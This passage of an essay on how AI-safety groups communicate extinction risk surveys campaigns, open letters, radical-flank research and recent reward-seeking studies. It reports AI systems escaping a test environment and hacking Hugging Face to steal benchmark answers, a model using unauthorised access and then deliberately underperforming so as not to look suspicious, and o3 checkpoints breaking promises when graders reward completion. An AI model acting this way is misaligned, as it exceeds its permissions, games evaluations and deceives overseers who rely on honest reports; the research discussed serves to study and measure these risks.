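ControlAI was not always so direct. Alfour writes that, to get funding started, it ran short campaigns that mentioned extinction among many other things. One was about the EU's AI Act and another was about deepfakes, which ControlAI warned "can steal your face, your voice, and your identity." The headline of its current home page, *Superintelligent AI*, is "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war."

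By February 2026, just over a year into the campaign, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had given their support. The House of Lords held two debates that January, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

The statement that the lawmakers signed is milder than the home page. The text, reproduced in a comment under *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, credits specialised AI with helping growth and public services, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also asks for binding regulation. The briefing that led to the statement was candid, but a lawmaker could sign it without personally claiming that AI might kill everyone.

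### The Future of Life Institute's letters

The Future of Life Institute's main change was to ask for more. In a 2015 letter, it supported research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which most ML researchers could endorse. In a March 2023 letter, it asked companies to pause developing giant AI systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the letter to stop companies from building more powerful models, and that he thought their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

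In October 2025 the institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures. Few of the signatories can have been ML researchers, but the first condition would give researchers a large say in whether the ban ended.

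| | Danger it led with | What it asked for | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (before 2023, Hendrycks's roadmap) | From hazards of ML to extinction | From research to "a global priority" | From ML researchers to leaders and the public |
| MIRI | Extinction throughout | From alignment research to a worldwide halt | From technical people to policymakers |
| ControlAI | From several dangers, including deepfakes, to extinction | From separate campaigns to a ban on superintelligence | Lawmakers and the public throughout |
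| Future of Life Institute | From AI that is not robust or beneficial to superintelligence | From research to a pause, then a prohibition | From researchers to the public |

Only the Center and ControlAI clearly became more candid about the danger. MIRI was already candid, and the institute's requests changed more than its stated fears did. None of the four switched from a technical pitch to a candid one when addressing ML researchers, so their experience is a poor test of which pitch works on researchers.

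### Milder language survives, and partly returns

Other organisations kept to respectable subjects or moved towards them. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The new name could still cover catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, but "security" makes people think of a human enemy, whereas arguments about catastrophic risk mostly concern the AI system itself. Alfour complained that if the institute's staff care mainly about extinction, their report on AI trends is wrong to omit it.

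By early 2026, people who disagreed about much else thought that public attention to the danger had faded. Alfour wrote that the 2023 statement was "getting old" and that the people involved had been "less explicit since then". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, Amodei (2026) wrote that "the pendulum has swung" and that AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, now drove many political decisions, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

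Amodei blamed "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He wrote that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which he said made a backlash inevitable. Alfour instead blamed the people who had stayed tactful, because they had left politicians and the public uninformed for a decade. After a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and safety insiders condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a technical community preoccupied with existential risk had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition.

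Politicians could have lost interest for other reasons, such as the money AI companies were making or a fear of falling behind China, so the fading doesn't show whether Amodei or Alfour was right. Amodei's explanation predicts that blunt warnings will polarise the politicians who hear them, whereas Alfour's predicts that politicians will become concerned once briefed. The 112 British supporters fit Alfour's account somewhat better, but nobody gave a comparable group of lawmakers a milder briefing.

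### The "Spectre" and the replies to it

In the February post, Alfour also argues that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk that it could cause extinction, but that policy groups see persuasion as the obstacle and so guard their respectability. Experts had told ControlAI that politicians could not listen to talk of extinction and that it should focus on "current issues". Alfour thinks the lawmakers' support proved those experts wrong.

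Alfour then asks why so few people took the direct approach, and points to what looks like a series of coincidences. An investor who worries about extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a company's safety department, or an evaluation group if conflicts of interest are a concern. Someone interested in policy can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Each choice is defensible, but together they leave hardly anyone telling the public about the risk. Alfour calls the process that keeps producing such alternatives "the Spectre". It needs nobody in charge, and comes from people's unease and self-interest and from a community that rewards overly clever plans.

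The commenters' main objection was that ControlAI's results couldn't support such a sweeping accusation. One counted 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members, about 5%, among the 112 supporters. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found only one, Ben Lake, who had spoken about superintelligence. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion on the harms of chatbots, so a few dozen signatures on a statement critical of AI may not be hard to get. Alfour answered that the post was meant to show that the warnings about respectability had been groundless, not to report on ControlAI's impact. The commenter replied that someone who accuses everybody else of avoidance needs evidence that the alternative works better.

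Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Information might be enough to get politicians to sign a statement, but they would have to accept the whole argument to pass such a law. Alfour answered that this was easy to say in hindsight, when the statements already existed and the laws did not, and asked the commenter to explain more fully what makes an action "real". Alfour was aiming for a series of increasingly difficult political actions that the public could verify.

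Technical work also had defenders. Lake's speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, one of the evaluation groups that Alfour dismisses. A commenter who otherwise admired the campaign argued that such research lets advocates point to what researchers have tried and how it failed, and that without it companies could tell politicians that nobody knew whether their systems were dangerous. If the commenter is right, candid briefings depend on the kind of work that mainstream framing helped attract researchers to.

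The sharpest exchange was about ControlAI's earlier deepfake campaign. One commenter called it misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected this and defended the campaign's claims about fraud and sexual images made without consent. In the debate over robustness, researchers similarly wonder whether a safety advocate really cares about the problem being presented. Even an organisation committed to candour can face this suspicion if it once led its messaging with a different issue.

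These replies don't refute Alfour's weaker claim. Many British politicians were willing to hear about extinction and then publicly support a campaign about it. But that doesn't establish the stronger claim that people doing evaluations or interpretability research are mostly avoiding the truth.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Sam Altman, who had favoured fast development, afterwards said companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

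A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter requesting tools to slow AI development. The full text, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, never uses the word "extinction". It warns of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language "notably careful and slightly vague".

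Thezvi thought the letter was deliberately vague, and rightly so, because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded one. Soares called the letter "softpedaling" and went through it clause by clause. Where it mentions that society may need time to "address emerging risks", for example, Soares suspected that readers would think of models that sometimes escape from their test environments, while signatories would have in mind machines that replace humanity. If so, the letter gained support because two groups could read the same words differently, which is also the usual complaint about the term "AI accidents". Soares did welcome the acknowledgment that society might need to buy time.

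Six weeks later, individual employees were much blunter. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, and that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, whom Soares had described as apparently unaware of the extinction argument, talked on television about legislation on "catastrophic risks". But a senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility", the reaction that those wary of candour had feared.

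Amodei changed his own position that month, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic had the agents been more capable. He still thought that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation is plausible, but it also suits his company, which spent those three years building stronger models. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, by the columnist Olson (2026), criticised the essay.

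In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing principles for laws to slow the most advanced AI. They included embedded outside evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He traced his concern to 2016 and linked to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on which he was first author and which had deliberately set superintelligence aside. However, he continued to call a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so MIRI would still place him some way from the candid end. He and Soares differ about the remedy and probably about the odds, and a reader can't tell from his milder proposals whether he is holding anything back.

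### What ML researchers made of it

Signatures are the most visible evidence of how researchers responded, and they suggest that wording matters to some of them. Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of existential risk, had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, an earlier and broader list from the Future of Life Institute. He did not sign the extinction statement, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted, nor did any leader at Meta, where he ran AI research. In 2026 Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier". Its milder wording may have made that easier, but by then Meta also had different leaders and the news about Hugging Face was widely known.

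"Pacing the Frontier", a carefully worded one-paragraph statement, also drew signatures from people with conflicting views. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed it and wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Another OpenAI employee signed it but opposed a stop and looked forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". A signature therefore doesn't show that the signer accepts the catastrophic case.

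Thezvi reproduces a rough estimate of the share of each company's employees who had signed on the first day:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

The employee numbers include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't do research, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Some people also don't sign letters simply because they haven't seen them. The number of anonymous signatures is more telling. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list, records 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter preferred not to attach their names to a mild statement that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. They may have wanted to avoid harassment or publicity, or worried about future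 employers. Whatever their reasons, signing in public still seemed risky to some of the people best placed to judge.

Some researchers responded to the candid case by arguing against it. In the discussion of MIRI's writing rules, a commenter worried about AI pointed to "AI is easy to control", an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose. The commenter strongly disagreed with the essay but thought MIRI couldn't claim that Pope and Belrose weren't experts. A public campaign can ignore such a rebuttal for some time because few politicians will read it, but among ML researchers it is likely to circulate as widely as the warning.

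The surveys of AI researchers don't show that the new messages changed many minds. The AI Impacts median had not risen by late 2023, several months after the extinction statement. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in mid-2024, shortly after MIRI published its communications strategy, and few named existential risk as their greatest worry. The September 2026 majority for a slowdown comes from another survey that asked a different question, so comparing it with the earlier results can't show how much opinion changed.

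Even with a well-designed series of surveys, it would be hard to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of AI progress, because the two arrived together. GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out in March 2023, and the extinction statement followed two months later. In 2026 OpenAI's disclosure and the employees' letter came only a week apart. The timing coincides because organisations speak up when AI has just alarmed people, and MIRI gave the new models as one of its reasons for changing its approach. A researcher who became worried in either period could have been reacting to the models, the warnings or seeing respected colleagues sign them.

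The period between these two waves is slightly stronger evidence that events moved researchers more than messages did. From May 2024 to early 2026, MIRI and ControlAI were more direct than ever, yet Amodei and Alfour both thought that attention to the danger had declined. Large numbers of employees at the AI companies signed something only after models had attacked a real company. This isn't conclusive, because models also improved a great deal during that period and the earlier warnings may have affected how researchers understood the attack. Someone who had heard the catastrophic case and dismissed it in 2023 would have recognised a system that pursued its score by means its makers never intended, while someone who had never heard it might have seen an expensive bug.

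## Ways of combining the two, and whether the distinction still holds

One way for an author who fears extinction to combine the two approaches is layered disclosure, which means leading with the technical problem and stating the motive where any reader will find it. The 2021 roadmap did only the first, because its ratings of "permanent catastrophes" were in an appendix.

A better example is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published this December by the company Hobbhahn founded. It gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more or less common. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors wrote it, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A note under their names says that judgements about the work's role "in reducing AI risk" belong to the Apollo authors alone, and links to a separate post on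 Apollo's vision for the subject. Apollo is also open about its interests in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), which says that it wants to understand whether and how scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, will arise in future systems.

Layering suits work with several authors, whose motives may differ. A candid first paragraph would have required all seven authors to agree on it, or some of them to put their names to a fear they didn't share. Layering also avoids most of the conditions for a bait-and-switch, since readers can learn the motive before they commit to anything.

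Authors decide what "any reader will find" means, and they have a reason to interpret it loosely. Readers also infer importance from order, so if extinction is an author's main reason for the work, putting it behind a link suggests that it is secondary. Soares would say that such an author hasn't named the main problem. Even Apollo's note refers only to "AI risk", which could mean extinction or a badly behaved chatbot. Layering is harder still in a conference submission, where authors can't link to their vision because review is anonymous.

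### Claiming only that the risk is not negligible

Krueger tried another compromise, which was to discuss extinction openly but claim little about it. By 2 December 2019 he had written two posts about this on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. One, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, lists eight rules of thumb that let a busy researcher dismiss the catastrophic case without studying it:

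- Only outsiders such as Elon Musk are worried.
- Alarm about new technology has usually been wrong.
- Nobody has a concrete account of how it would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- Nobody can test it.
- It is too extreme.
- It doesn't fit the experience of researchers whose own systems are "dumb as doorknobs".
- It is too far off to plan for.

A commenter who claimed to be one of the more senior AGI safety researchers called some of these "intentional strawmen", because Krueger didn't believe the assumptions behind them, and said such posts were alienating. But people can use a rule even if it rests on a false assumption.

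In the companion post, *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk* (Krueger, 2019), he gave three core claims for ML researchers to address:

1. Advanced AI increases the risk of human extinction by a non-trivial amount, for example 1%.
2. To reduce that risk, people need to know how to build safe systems, know that they know, and prevent others from building unsafe ones.
3. Reducing it seems to be an ethical priority, because the work is high-impact, neglected, and difficult but tractable.

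Krueger estimated that he had spent 100 to 400 hours discussing the subject with ML researchers during his master's and doctorate. He had recently been stressing how unpredictable the future is and barely mentioning his own estimate of the risk, "with good results" that he doesn't specify. The one session he describes is weak evidence, since about 30 people expressed interest and three came. Even in this modest form, the first claim had the least support, partly because he had no highly plausible concrete scenario to offer. The phrase "ethical priority" also alarmed people until he explained that he meant it in the same sense that fighting climate change is an ethical priority.

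One commenter complained that nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one. Krueger answered that he had meant more than 1% and gave the number only to show what "non-trivial" meant. A more serious problem is that someone who hears "at least 1%" will probably assume the speaker's own estimate is not far above 1%. If it is 40%, the statement is true but leaves the listener badly misinformed, much like the commuting figures. Krueger wanted to make his case "honestly", and a speaker can correct this impression by adding, "My own estimate is much higher, but you only need to accept 1% to think the problem deserves work", although some listeners will then take in only the part about the higher estimate.

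### Leaving bluntness to other groups

A third option is to divide the labour, so that some groups speak bluntly, as MIRI has chosen to, and others seem moderate beside them. Sociologists call the blunt part of a movement its radical flank. The flank might help the moderates by contrast, or make the whole movement look unreasonable. Waging Nonviolence (2022) credits the term "radical flank effect" to Herbert Haines, who studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that radicals had helped moderates.

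Donations can rise for many reasons, so later researchers ran experiments. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two, with 2,772 participants in total. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The group either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the moderates was 73.2 points among people who had read about the damage and stone-throwing, against 69.3 among those who had read about the marches. The first group's demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates, though radical demands did reduce support for the group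 that made them.

This weakens the case for a division of labour in AI safety, because the field's blunt groups are mostly radical in what they say and ask for. MIRI, for example, publishes books and essays, but its call for a worldwide halt resembles the demand to end fossil fuels within a year, which did not help the moderates.

Other studies disagree about whether radical tactics help. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), published by the Climate Emergency Fund, a campaign fund with a stake in the answer, cites polls taken before and after protests by the British group Just Stop Oil in 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. But in an experiment on 8,001 French people, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no gain for a moderate group, and less support for the protesters and for climate policies. Anthropocene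 Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies in which extreme tactics reduced support for the activists but not for the cause. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found a gain for moderates in a British dispute over university catering. In its American experiment on fracking, the only effect was less support for the radicals.

*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, may explain part of the disagreement. It found that moderates gained from a radical flank only when they actively distanced themselves from it.

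That condition creates an ethical problem, because the arrangement is honest only where the groups really disagree. AI safety insiders could sincerely distance themselves from the violent attack discussed in Transformer. But MIRI's communications manager wrote that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with MIRI in private. If those people publicly said that MIRI goes too far, they would be misrepresenting their own views.

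*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post about AI safety, distinguishes "radicals", who advocate burdensome restrictions on AI, from "moderates", who look for measures easy enough that AI companies might adopt them. One person claimed in reply that moderates "are selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". If so, the moderates are sincere, but outsiders learn less from their moderation than it seems.

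These studies tested the public or students, and none tested how experts judge a dispute in their own field. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their participants read about both groups in quick succession, which makes contrast more likely. With a longer gap, people's impression of the first group may instead carry over to the second, as could happen when an ML researcher reads a MIRI essay in January and reviews a robustness paper in May.

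### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

Each of these compromises treats the technical problem and the fear behind it as separate, which they mostly were in 2016. The cleaning robot that switched off its own vision was imaginary. The real example that December, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, was the boat that crashed for points, and researchers could explain its behavior without a theory of what it wanted.

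*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions several later cases that looked less like badly written scoring rules. In 2022, researchers described a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. By 2025, others had found that training a model on overt cheating made it misbehave on prompts unlike those in its training. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitting a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

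Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI wanted to measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the team changed what the model believed.

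They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse this. Both preferences have to be there, because in early trials a model that learned what one authority liked often assumed that the others liked it too. Let $p$ be how often a copy shows a feature, such as double quotation marks, when it believes that the grader wants it and the developer doesn't, and $q$ how often when it believes the opposite. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

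$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with its grader.

The team then ran a similar test with honesty in place of quotation marks. In this test, a model has promised a supervisor something and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The team used checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 during training. The late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents was close to 87%, so it mostly kept its promise only when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty.

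A product manager can read that result as showing that a coding assistant breaks promises, while someone who fears a treacherous turn can read it as showing that a system's good behaviour depends on who is evaluating it. These two readers are now looking at the same graph, whereas in 2016 they would have been looking at different examples, a robot and a superintelligence.

The same is true of research on how such habits spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the subject as ordinary engineering and borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will become common during training:

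$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of a model's attempts that show the behaviour, $L$ is the log-odds of that share, $g$ is how far the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant set by the training recipe. For the same $g$, a behaviour that appears in half of attempts gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A company can use this relationship to catch annoying habits early, and van der Weij's team asks a similar question about misaligned traits. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

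Several of Krueger's eight heuristics are no longer persuasive as a result. Researchers can test part of the worry and see it in systems they train, and many of the people voicing it are experts. Researchers can still object that "It's just too extreme" as easily as before.

The two concerns still don't match perfectly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model gets high reward by unintended actions, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would get high reward and acts on that. The boat was only reward hacking, while a model that considers faking its test results, decides that a grader would notice, and does the work properly is only reward-seeking. The familiar name made the subject respectable, but it also makes this difference easier to overlook. Meinke, who co-wrote both the Højmark and the van der Weij papers, says that many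 academics miss it and think of the new results as the old problem.

Among mainstream technical problems, reward hacking was always the closest match to concerns about extinction. A researcher who works on safe exploration or malware detection still has to either explain how the work relates to extinction or leave extinction out.

### How much the results show, and whether a paper should say so

The o3 result bears mainly on the third claim in Carlsmith's chain of six, that building systems with safe goals is much harder than building ones that only look useful. It bears much less on whether such systems would seek power, or enough of it to disempower everyone. A model might pursue only high scores, or it might seek its grader's approval to protect some other goal. The second possibility is closer to what people who fear a treacherous turn have in mind. Højmark and colleagues say their definition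 doesn't distinguish between the two.

The result may also not generalize. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why from one failed replication, but it is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

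People also disagree about events outside the laboratory. Meinke points out that training had never rewarded OpenAI's models for hacking into Hugging Face, and concludes that they did it because they had become general reward-seekers. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes two common readings of this year's hacking incidents, either that the companies' security and testing were slapdash or that models are about to slip out of their makers' control. Both could be partly right, since poor security would explain how the models got out and reward-seeking would explain why they tried.

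Much of the disagreement is about how surprising the evidence should be. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and thinks the o3 result is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. That reader should move to about 9.5%. A colleague who also starts at 5% but thinks the result is equally likely either way should stay there, and neither has reasoned badly. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* asserts that ML researchers have already made up their minds and that more "scary papers and demos" won't move them, which would be true of the colleague but not of the first reader.

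The abstract by Højmark and colleagues doesn't mention extinction. It ends with the claim that models "may act against their developers' intentions" when they expect a reward for it. The team goes further in explaining why the subject matters, describing models that behave perfectly in training and very differently in deployment, and a reward-seeker that might "attempt to seize the reward process directly". An author who thinks this could end in extinction might want to say so in the paper.

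Meinke's complaint about academics is a good reason to go at least as far as the team did. Readers who aren't told that a reward-seeker may behave well only under supervision may mistake the paper for another story about a boat. But that warning is about unsupervised behaviour, which reviewers can assess and later experiments can test. A claim about extinction also depends on the rest of Carlsmith's chain, and some co-authors may not believe it. Those who believe it can say that the view is theirs alone, as the Apollo authors did for their broader judgements about AI risk.
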